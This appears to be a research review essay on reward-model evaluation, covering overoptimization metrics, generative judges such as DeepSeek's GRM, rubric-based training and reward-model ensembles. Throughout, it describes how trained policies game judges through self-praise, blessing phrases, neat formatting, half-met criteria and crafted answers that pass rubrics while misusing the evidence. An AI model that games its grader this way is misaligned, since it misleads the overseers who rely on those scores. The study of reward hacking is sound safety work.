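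Benchmarks differ in how they build such pairs, and Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested how much this matters. With 14 reward models and mathematical problems, they fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve to the gold reward, *f*, and the proxy reward, *g*, and defined the degree of overoptimization as

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^{d_{\max}} |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^{d_{\max}} f(x)\,dx}$$

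which is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the gold one. This number predicted PPO results well (r² above 0.7), but measuring it took more than 500,000 model runs per reward model. Kim and colleagues therefore looked for cheap tests that track it. RewardBench's mathematics pairs set short human solutions against long answers from a version of GPT-4, and scores on them explained at most 3% of the variation in γ. Tests with several right and several wrong answers from many different models explained 70 to 94%, depending on the policy and the scoring rule. Optimizing a test too far had a cost of its own, since the design that matched γ most closely predicted PPO results less well than some others did.

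*RewardBench 2* trained policies by PPO with 17 scalar reward models. Accuracy on the benchmark roughly predicted policy improvement only among the low-scoring reward models. Those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised the policy's average result on nine other tests from 54.1 to around 60. Sharing a base model with the policy mattered more than the reward model's score, and top-scoring models often failed to improve a policy built on a different base model. DeepSeek's GRM is built on Google's Gemma, so most policies would have a different base model, but nobody has shown that the effect extends to judges whose scores come from written text.

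Across the generative reward models that Lai and colleagues tested, accuracy correlated with the quality of the trained policies at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. On HelpSteer3, all the accuracies fell between 73% and 76%, a range so narrow that other influences can easily hide the effect of accuracy. A score that also requires sound reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. Those correlations may be inflated because some of the judges were trained with a reward for sound reasons, but they fit the idea that a judge that is right for the wrong reasons later misleads a policy. The link is equally weak in tests of personal preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.03 to 0.37 between scores on three benchmarks and PPO results.

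### What are one to five points worth in training?

Suppose a judge compares two answers and is right with probability *p*, and its mistakes fall at random. Correct verdicts push the policy towards better answers and wrong ones push it back, so the net push is proportional to 2*p* − 1. At 70% accuracy, about where DeepSeek's GRM stands with one greedy judgment, this is 0.40. One more point of accuracy raises it to 0.42, or by 5%, and five more points raise it to 0.50, or by 25%. The policy would then need at most about a fifth fewer steps to get equally far. (Ties and GRPO's rescaling change these numbers, but not their order of magnitude.)

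Sampling noise is close to this picture of random mistakes, so a gain from extra votes should mostly speed up training. The policy can, however, find shared errors and produce more of them. In a rough straight-line fit to Wang's 12 settings, fooling falls by about 2.3 points for each additional point of AUC. Eight votes raised the GRM's AUC on ReaLMistake by 2.2 points, which would correspond to about five points less fooling. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because Wang's judges differed only in their shared errors, while votes remove only the noise.

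A judge's accuracy in its weakest subject may also matter more than its average accuracy. The correlation with human votes rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues scored each reward model mainly by its worst categories. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the judge is weak. DeepSeek's GRM remained at chance on MBPP-Plus even with 32 votes, so the extra judgments raised its average accuracy but not its lowest.

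Benchmark accuracy may also mislead because the policy trains only on its own outputs, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* points out. Testing the judge on answers from the policy's starting model does not fully solve this. When Wen and colleagues did so, the correlation between accuracy and PPO results rose only from 0.61 to 0.65.

A gain of one to five points from sampling more judgments should therefore make training somewhat faster, but it is weak evidence that the final policy will be better and weaker evidence that overoptimization will start later. Improving the judge itself can help far more if it removes mistakes that the policy would otherwise learn to exploit, even if it raises the benchmark score no more than extra sampling does.

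## Does writing new criteria for each judgment stop a policy from gaming them?

Writing new principles for every judgment probably gives a GRM only a weak defence against overoptimization. The policy never faces a fixed rubric, but it only has to do well on average over the lists of principles that the GRM tends to write, and that mix of lists stays the same throughout training. Benchmark accuracy does not measure this defence. In the closest experiment, changing the criteria at random preserved some quality late in training, but most of the decline remained.

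### The moving-target argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A policy that trains against a fixed rubric meets the same criteria at every step, so it can learn cheap ways to satisfy them.
2. A GRM samples its principles, so the criteria for a query differ from one judgment to the next.
3. The policy writes its answer before the GRM writes the list, so it cannot tailor the answer to that list.

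The conclusion is that the policy can score well reliably only by writing good answers. This does not follow, because a policy can learn what pays on average without knowing which list comes next. Write *P*(*p*) for the chance that the GRM writes the list *p*, and E[*s* | *y*, *p*] for the average score of answer *y* under that list. The expected reward is

$$R(y) = \sum_p P(p)\,\mathbb{E}[s \mid y, p]$$

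and it stays the same from step to step unless developers retrain the GRM. Suppose 60% of the lists reward a clear structure, and neat headings earn 2 points whenever they do. Headings then earn 1.2 points on average, and training reinforces them. (A student who knows that an exam draws ten questions from a bank of a hundred can't guess the ten, but can study the bank.)

The lists may also vary too little to stop a policy from gaming them. DeepSeek's GRM wrote three lists for the two JavaScript functions, and two of them have the same four criteria with the same weights. One published case is not enough to estimate how much the lists vary in general. Every prompt also contains a fixed set of four general criteria. One of these, level of detail, gives 9 or 10 points only to answers with ample detail on every aspect. If it causes a preference for longer answers, that preference will recur in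 every judgment.

Two points favour the argument. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a policy did not exploit a checker's error that occurred only half the time, so policies may sometimes fail to learn exploits that are rewarded unreliably. Averaging over many lists of criteria may also cover more of what matters than any one list does, but this benefit comes from having more criteria, so a long fixed rubric could provide it too.

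### How do policies game a fixed rubric?

A policy can exploit a judge's mistakes in applying a rubric, or gaps in the rubric itself. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, each with its own fixed rubric. A panel of stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same answers with the same rubrics as the training judge, so any gap between their scores came from how the judges applied the rubric. The panel's scores weren't used in training. In some runs the training judge was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. In others it was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92%.

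Every 25 steps, the team calculated the weighted share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upward. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended.

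Of the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, 36% had several parts, and the answer met only some of them. In another 35%, the judge treated an unstated point as if the answer had stated it, and in the remaining 29%, it accepted a related but different point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. None of these mistakes depends on a particular criterion. A judge that credits "name the drug and its dose" when the answer gives only the drug will probably credit half-met versions of other two-part criteria, so a policy can exploit the mistake however often the criteria change.

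The rubrics also had gaps. The panel compared medical answers from the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with answers from the original model. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when the rubric was in the prompt, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without the rubric. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less correct, 1.10 less relevant and 2.91 less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for what answers included, and only 9% for avoiding errors or other faults. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is much easier to list what an answer should include than every way it could go wrong.

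New principles could fill such gaps if the GRM wrote criteria that penalize faults. But its published list for the neuroscience review has no criterion for factual accuracy. (Mahmoud and colleagues trained each policy once, and their panel may share blind spots with the judges it checked.)

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to trace a policy's behaviour to any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a known bias. They describe a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and construct the training reward as

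$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

Here $J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is an ordinary rubric score, and *b* is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular output format. With α at 0.5, a 4-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. In those runs the training reward kept rising while the rubric score fell or levelled off. On medical questions, exploitation began around step 68 for blessing phrases and around step 460 for self-praise. The policy that learned self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for a policy trained without a bonus and 42.8 for the untrained model.

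If only some lists of criteria reward a feature, the policy gets a smaller average bonus for it. When Wang and colleagues varied the bonus size α between 0.3 and 1.0, the policy found shortcuts faster with a larger bonus but still found them with the smaller one. After finding the format shortcut on instruction-following tasks, it took about 140 steps to raise the shortcut's share from 20% to 30%, regardless of α. The comparison is imperfect because their bonus was steady, while a bonus from changing lists would come and go.

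### Removing criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward whose criteria change at each training step. The method removes a random 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria and calculates the reward from the rest. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same reduced list, so their scores remain comparable. The full rubrics average about 27 to 30 criteria. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. Every 20 steps, it and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored the policy on separate benchmarks, giving a proxy score and a gold score respectively.

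Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score in medicine peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its proxy score rose to 72%. The table shows averages over steps 400 to 600, after the decline had begun. The gap is the proxy score minus the gold score, in percentage points.

| Policy and subject | Gold, no dropout | Gold, 30% | Gold, 50% | Gap, no dropout | Gap, 30% | Gap, 50% |
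|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 37.2 | 29.9 | 29.5 |
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 38.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 46.6 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 46.9 | 43.2 | 44.4 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 48.1 | 45.2 | 43.9 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 50.0 | 50.7 | 52.5 |

Dropout narrowed the gap in five of the six settings. It helped most with the largest policy in science, where it removed about a fifth of the gap. For the same policy in medicine, it removed about a twentieth. Part of the gap comes from a lenient judge rather than from gaming, since the gap in the medical run was already 29 points before it widened, so the decline in gold score is a better measure. In science, the largest policy's gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with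 50% dropout, so about three quarters of the decline remained. The peaks were similar, so a developer who could recognise the peak and stop there would gain little from dropout. In medicine, removing 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower gold score than removing none.

The team ran most settings only once. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter policy in medicine, where two runs with 50% dropout had gold scores of 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. Science was the only domain where any gain in the table exceeded the 3.1-point difference between these two runs.

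The team's own analysis agrees with the objection about averages. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion *k*, and $\delta_{k,i}$ the difference between answer *i*'s verdict on it (1 or 0) and the group's average verdict. If the program removes each criterion with probability *f*, the answer's lead over its group has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\,\delta_{k,i}, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

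before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. On average, dropout shrinks every lead by the same factor, which makes no difference after GRPO's normalization. Its other effect is noise, which is largest for answers whose lead depends on a single heavy criterion. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points because of one criterion with weight 4, and another leads by 4 because of four criteria with weight 1. With *f* at one half, both lead by 2 on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the answer that depends on one criterion and 1 for the other. The team suggests that this noise slows the learning of single-criterion tricks more than it slows broad improvement, though they call this an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

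Combining many judgments makes the reward more accurate, but it also makes the criteria more predictable, so if the intuition is right, it would remove most of the benefit. Averaging 32 independent draws would cut the standard deviation from 2 to 0.35, and the reward would barely differ from the reward under the full rubric. DeepSeek's GRM writes one list of criteria for all the answers in a judgment, so training on single judgments resembles dropout, while training on the total of 32 judgments resembles using one long, fixed rubric.

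Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout as well. If three criteria test the same thing, removing each independently at a rate of 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time, while removing them as a block does so half the time. Block removal gave gold scores 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent removal in the six settings, although it scored 1.1 points lower in the other pair of medical runs with the 4-billion-parameter policy. A GRM has a similar problem if its new lists reword old criteria. In DeepSeek's published judgments, which cover queries about neuroscience, JavaScript and cryptocurrency, the GRM wrote a criterion that rewards clear structure or organization for all three. A policy that formats every answer neatly would score better on that criterion each time.

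### Gaps that recur in generated criteria

New criteria help only if they don't have the same gaps as the old ones. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in rubrics written by language models, using questions that the supplied evidence cannot answer. One question demanded a single percentage, without hedging, for the chance that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents reported no prevention trials. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave full credit for 0.0% on prevention, as if a lack of evidence showed a lack of effect. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that declined to give a number scored 36.

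In the full test, Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score high. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored that answer and an honest one. Claude Opus 5 then checked the designed answer against a list of what the evidence does and does not permit an answer to claim. An attack succeeded if the designed answer violated that list and still scored at least as high as the honest one. Depending on which of 11 models wrote the rubrics, attacks succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 questions, and on 36% to 98% of 45 questions selected as difficult. No attack on the 45 succeeded when the rubric followed the list of permitted claims. The success rates depend heavily on the checker. With the same 45 rubrics and answers, three checkers gave rates of 33%, 76% and 67%.

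Three models also wrote several rubrics for each of the 45 difficult questions. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six per question, and on 27 questions attacks succeeded against some of its rubrics but not others, so a new rubric can block an attack that worked against an earlier one. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote three per question, had mixed results on only 7 questions, and its overall attack success rate of 81.5% implies that attacks beat all three rubrics on at least 32. On questions like those, writing a new rubric offers little protection. The test may understate the benefit of new rubrics, because the attacker read each one before answering, which a policy in training cannot do. Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the attack success rate by 7 to 18 percentage points but left it at 22% or more.

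In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) search for such gaps and repair them before training. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. For example, if a rubric checks only that the answer names Paris as the capital of France, an answer that also places Paris in Asia will pass. A separate judge confirms the defect, and another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the faulty answer now loses credit and a reviewing model approves. The process runs for at most seven rounds.

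The repaired rubrics averaged 77.1% accuracy on nine sets of labelled answer pairs, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one step and 74.0% for the best earlier method. The number of criteria barely grew, from 4.4 to 4.7 on one benchmark, so the gain came from better criteria. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing an answer that contained them.

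Three policies trained with the repaired rubrics had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics. The evidence about gaming is indirect because these comparisons don't track a gold score through training. It is mainly that the lead persists after the evaluation corrects for length and formatting. The repairs also stop before training begins, so the policy trains against a fixed rubric.

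DR Tulu, a method for training research assistants, continues to repair its criteria during training. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), it adds negative rules when the policy finds new tricks, so a trick can stop raising the reward once a rule covers it. A GRM's lists vary at random, not in response to the policy, so a trick that raises the reward on average continues to do so.

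### Answers can influence the criteria

The objection about averages assumes that an answer has no effect on which list the GRM writes. Under SPCT it can have one, because the GRM reads the answers before it writes its principles. The expected reward becomes

$$R(y) = \sum_p P(p \mid y)\,\mathbb{E}[s \mid y, p]$$

where *P*(*p* | *y*) also depends on the query and on the other answers in the prompt. A policy can raise this reward by scoring better on the likely lists, or by making favourable lists more likely. Under a fixed rubric, even one with dropout, it can only score better.

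The cryptocurrency judgment suggests how an answer might steer the criteria. The user wanted correct prices, but the GRM also gave credit for guidance on analysis and for recommended resources, which made up nearly all of the winning answer. The GRM might have written the same criteria from the query alone, so the case proves little. But a policy trained on such rewards could learn to replace a hard request with an easier one and still score well. It could also learn to advertise its answers' strengths, which the GRM might then turn into criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool judges that applied rubrics.

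The GRM can also choose criteria on which the answers differ, but this may not be a benefit. *Rubric Dropout* tested POW3R, a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ. In medicine, the 8-billion-parameter policy had a gold score of 27.0% with POW3R, 28.2% with the ordinary rubric and 30.1% with 50% dropout. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra weight falls on the criteria that the policy is learning to game. The difference from the ordinary rubric is small for a single run, and the experiment used a simplified version of POW3R.

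If a GRM wrote its principles from the query alone, the answers could not influence them. Liu and colleagues propose writing and storing the principles in a separate stage to improve efficiency, but the GRM would still read the answers before writing the principles.

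## Has a policy been trained against many combined judgments?

DeepSeek trained a policy against many combined judgments at least once, when it aligned its V3 model in 2024, but it published only the judge's accuracy, not the effect on the policy. Liu and colleagues combined up to 32 judgments in 2025 but trained no policy. They list online reinforcement learning, in which the GRM would score new answers at every step, as future work, and they name the computation this requires as the obstacle. Researchers have since trained policies against GRMs, but with a fixed number of judgments. The best tests of how the number of judges affects a policy use ensembles of scalar reward models.

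### What would 32 judgments cost in training?

A small GRPO step might use eight queries with eight answers each, or 64 answers. If an answer averages 500 tokens, the policy writes 32,000 tokens. Judgments from the small GRMs that Li and colleagues compared in the EnGRICH paper average roughly 300 tokens, so this estimate uses 300 when the GRM judges one answer at a time. DeepSeek's GRM judges all eight answers to a query in one text, assumed here to be 1,200 tokens, or 150 per answer.

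| Judgments (k) | Tokens written, one answer at a time | Tokens written, eight answers together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,200 | 9,600 |
| 8 | 153,600 | 76,800 |
| 32 | 614,400 | 307,200 |

The GRM generates less text than the policy when it makes one judgment, but roughly 10 to 19 times as much when it makes 32. Each token also takes more arithmetic if the GRM is the larger model, nearly seven times as much for a 27-billion-parameter GRM as for a 4-billion-parameter policy. At these sizes, judging eight answers together once would take twice as much arithmetic as generating them, and judging them 32 times would take about 65 times as much.

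The GRM also has to process the answers it judges. Eight answers of 500 tokens make a 4,000-token prompt. DeepSeek shuffles the answers before each judgment, so the system can reuse little of its processing from one judgment to the next. Across 256 judgments, that comes to about a million prompt tokens per step. Processing a prompt is faster than generating text because the network handles many prompt tokens at once, but it still takes computation. The meta reward model then has to process all 256 judgments.

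Liu and colleagues note that writing eight judgments in parallel adds little delay, but this holds only if there are spare processors. The total computation still grows eightfold, and a processor generating the eighth critique could generate another answer instead. With the variances from the earlier example (2.25 for the noise and 2 for the long-run scores), the rule for splitting a fixed budget gives a best *k* of about 1.4 when the policy and the GRM are the same size, and below one when the GRM is seven times as large.

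Agnihotri and Kapoor likewise say that repeatedly sampling critiques takes a large share of the compute in each reinforcement learning step. They add that DeepSeek avoided neural reward models when training R1 to reason, because of the compute required and because policies exploit such models. Their own decision model would need only 128 short passes for the 64 answers, two per answer to cover both orders of the options.

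### What do laboratories do?

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the clearest use of combined judgments in training. DeepSeek had V3 judge the answer pairs in RewardBench, first with a single judgment and then by a majority of six votes. Voting raised the average score from 87.0 to 89.6. Reasoning gained most, from 84.3 to 89.2, while ordinary chat stayed at 96.9. V3 had no special training as a judge, but with six votes it scored higher than the 27-billion-parameter GRM later did with 32 (88.5). DeepSeek therefore used V3 with voting to give feedback on open-ended questions during V3's own alignment, and states that this made the process more effective and robust.

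That statement is based on the RewardBench result, which measures accuracy on fixed answers. The report's section on V3 as a judge does not compare models aligned with and without voting, so it is unclear whether the 2.6-point gain improved the policy. V3 was also judging a policy derived from the same pretrained model. If both learned the same false claim, the policy will repeat it and V3 will probably accept it in all six votes.

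DeepSeek went further in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), replacing scalar reward models with a GRM that uses rubrics for tasks that a program cannot check. The policy itself acts as the GRM, and reinforcement learning trains it both to answer and to judge. DeepSeek reports that this gives "highly robust scoring" and needs only a small set of human annotations, but the passage contains no measurements for either claim. It also doesn't mention repeated judgments or voting. In the larger V4 model, which uses 49 billion parameters per token, generating each critique token would take as much compute as generating an answer token.

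The GRM from SPCT is a separate model that stays fixed once its training ends, whereas the judge in V4 shares a network with the policy and changes along with it. Training the judge on labelled examples could correct a weakness while the policy is learning to exploit it. But training the network to give better answers also changes the judge, and the judge's errors are as similar to the policy's as they can be. Sampling the judge more often would not make them less similar.

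DeepSeek also used heavily repeated judging in mathematics. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a verifier to find flaws in proofs, then used it as the reward model for a policy that writes proofs. As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the team used more computation to verify new proofs and trained the verifier further with the results as labels. This takes less computation than voting at every training step, because the team needs the heavy judging only to label proofs, and the improved verifier can then judge many answers. As with voting, a flaw that the verifier misses every time can still be labelled as sound.

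The finished system also used repeated judging while searching for proofs. It wrote 64 verifications of each candidate proof and could stop once a proof passed all 64. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, but the search contributed to that score, so the result does not isolate the effect of repeated judging on the policy's training.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, reports a small training comparison. StepFun's GRM compares each answer with a fixed reference answer, so 64 answers need 64 comparisons and no tournament. StepFun trained an internal model for 200 steps with this GRM alone, and again with a meta reward model added. The second version did better on every benchmark, by 0.5% to 3%.

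That is direct evidence that a second model checking the GRM can improve a policy, and a similar model gave DeepSeek's GRM most of its gain over a greedy judgment. But StepFun compared a GRM with and without a meta reward model, not different numbers of judgments. A meta reward model could help by discounting a single bad judgment, without any voting. StepFun also subtracts a length penalty from the GRM's score, which keeps answers from growing during training. The penalty corrects a known error that the GRM's judgments share, which sampling more judgments could not do.

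Agnihotri and Kapoor summarise two other systems, both from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2 criticises its own answers against rubrics and compares them in pairs. Kimi K3 uses a judge that writes a rubric and ranks the answers in a tournament of pairwise comparisons, which resembles DeepSeek's self-written principles. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of GLM-5 and Qwen3 also build rubric-like criteria into training or data preparation. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role play include creativity, expressiveness and consistency over a long dialogue. According to the survey, developers often document these practices only in part, so a missing description of voting is weak evidence that a laboratory doesn't vote.

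### Policies trained with generative judges

Li and colleagues tested whether a better GRM trains a better policy. They froze four versions of a 12-billion-parameter GRM and used each to train a copy of the same 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. Each run lasted 100 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt.

The GRM compared two answers at a time and always wrote its most likely next token, so each comparison had one greedy judgment. The answers to a prompt met in a double-elimination tournament, in which an answer drops out after two losses. With ρ for an answer's final rank among the eight, its reward was

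$$r = 1 - \frac{\rho - 1}{7}$$

so the best answer got 1 and the worst got 0. A tournament of this kind takes 14 or 15 matches, and each answer plays between three and four on average. The reward therefore combines several judgments, but each concerns a different pair. At 300 tokens per match, the GRM would write about 270,000 tokens per step and 27 million in a run. Eight votes per match would raise the total for a run to about 215 million.

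The table shows the GRMs' average accuracy on seven benchmarks and the policies' results. The IFEval column is the share of prompts whose instructions the policy fully followed. The last two columns are win rates against reference answers, and the AlpacaEval 2 rate is adjusted for length. None of the evaluators supplied the training reward.

| What the GRM's own training rewarded | GRM accuracy | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
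|---|---|---|---|---|
| (policy before training) | | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| correct verdicts | 67.4 | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| verdicts and agreement with human reasons | 66.6 | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| the same, extended by a learned reward (RM-NLHF) | 67.2 | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| verdicts and points from human critiques (EnGRICH) | 70.3 | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

All four policies improved on the two win rates, but three ended slightly below their starting point on IFEval. That test has 541 prompts, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the declines could be due to chance. The first three GRMs are within a point of each other in accuracy, and their policies also scored close together. The EnGRICH version is 2.9 points more accurate than the verdict-only version, and the policy trained against it scored highest on every test.

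DeepSeek's GRM gains just as much accuracy from 32 judgments and the meta reward model. A policy would probably benefit less, though, because voting doesn't remove errors the judgments share, and EnGRICH's retraining could. It is also unclear from the final scores whether quality peaked before step 100.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test for RM-NLHF, the method in the fourth row of the table. They trained two 7-billion-parameter GRMs, one with a reward for correct verdicts only and one that also rewarded agreement with human critiques. Each GRM then trained a copy of the same 7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps. Four outside models compared the two policies' answers on Arena-Hard:

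| Outside judge | RM-NLHF policy wins | Verdict-only policy wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.7% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.0% | 37.7% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-Max (reasoning) | 49.5% | 44.0% | 6.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 41.6% | 11.2% |

All four favoured the RM-NLHF policy, but its lead ranged from about 5 to 23 points. Relying on one outside model as the gold standard could therefore have given a very different estimate of the gain. The RM-NLHF policy also wrote shorter answers, so a preference for longer answers cannot explain its lead.

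The same GRMs also picked the best of 2, 4 or 8 answers without any training of the policy. This is the percentage of correct answers on a mathematics test and a programming test:

| Answers to choose from | Mathematics, verdict-only GRM | Mathematics, RM-NLHF | Programming, verdict-only GRM | Programming, RM-NLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no selection | 62.9 | 62.9 | 77.1 | 77.1 |
| 2 | 63.7 | 64.9 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
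| 4 | 65.5 | 66.8 | 75.8 | 81.0 |
| 8 | 66.0 | 67.6 | 75.0 | 86.0 |

On the programming test, the verdict-only GRM did slightly worse each time it had more answers to choose from. Overoptimization would also lower the score, but the test has only 164 problems, so the two-point drop could be chance. The RM-NLHF version gained nine points over the same range. The experiment varied the number of answers, not the number of judgments, but it shows that having more answers to choose from helps only if the judge can recognise the better ones.

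*Reward Reasoning Model* comes somewhat closer to a reward made from many judgments. Its 32-billion-parameter judge trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on questions without reference answers, and the policy's accuracy on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which have answer keys, rose during training. Under the partial schedule of 32 matches per group, each answer was in eight matches on average. The paper did not vary the number of matches in training, so it does not show whether eight matches per answer work better than two.

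### Ensembles of scalar reward models

To get several judgments from scalar reward models, researchers had to train several models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used the gold-model design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They trained five small proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then optimized against either one proxy or a combination of all five.

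They concentrated on two cautious ways of combining the scores. One takes the lowest of the five. The other subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average:

$$r = \bar{r} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(r_i - \bar{r})^2$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Under best-of-n, both rules practically eliminated overoptimization and raised the gold reward by up to 70%, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Under PPO, they always reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance.

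Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They compared ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning with ensembles whose members were each pretrained separately. Both kinds produced better policies than a single reward model, and the separately pretrained ensembles did better than those that shared a base. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking. When policies were trained to be helpful, they increasingly formatted their answers as lists, and every member of the ensemble rewarded this.

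Ensemble members with the same base model tend to make the same mistakes because fine-tuning leaves most of what the base model learned in pretraining in place. The preference labels train them to give similar scores to answers like those in the data. For unfamiliar answers, which have no labels, they extrapolate from nearly the same internal features. Separately pretrained members extrapolate from different features, but they still learn from the same preferences. If people chose lists more often than they should have, every member learns to overrate lists.

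This may also explain part of the difference between the two papers. In Coste and colleagues' design, the gold model produces the labels, so a bias in the labels is by definition part of true quality. The proxies can only err by departing from the gold model, and these errors vary more between ensemble members than a bias that all members learned from the same human labels.

| Experiment | Judge during training | Varied the number of judges or judgments in training? | Measured quality independently of the reward? |
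|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | no policy trained | no | no |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | GRM with voting | no | no comparison with and without voting |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | GRM, with or without a meta reward model | no | yes, on benchmarks |
| Li and colleagues, EnGRICH | GRM, one judgment per match | no | yes, at the end |
| Wang and colleagues, RM-NLHF | GRM in a tournament | no | yes, at the end |
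| *Reward Reasoning Model* | GRM, several matches per answer | no | yes, during training |
| Raychev and colleagues | GRM, one judgment per answer order | no | yes, during training |
| Coste and colleagues | scalar models | yes, one or several | yes, during training |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | scalar models | yes, one or several | yes |

Only the two ensemble papers in the table do both, and their judges are not GRMs. (*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* also varied how many opinions went into the reward, but the opinions were people's recommendations.)

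The ensemble results probably overstate what repeated sampling can do, because five networks differ in ways that five samples from one network do not. Suppose a policy learns to open every answer by praising the question. Five separately pretrained reward models might score such an answer 9, 8, 4, 8 and 3. The average is 6.4, the lowest score is 3, and the variance is 5.8, so both cautious rules would cut the reward sharply. One GRM with a consistent bias towards praise might give 9, 8, 9, 9 and 8. The average is 8.6, the lowest score is 8, and the variance is 0.24, so the same rules would barely change the reward. Afrin and Shihab's audits found that even reward models from different families share many errors.

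DeepSeek's method also has no equivalent of the cautious rules, because it adds the scores and ignores how much they disagree.
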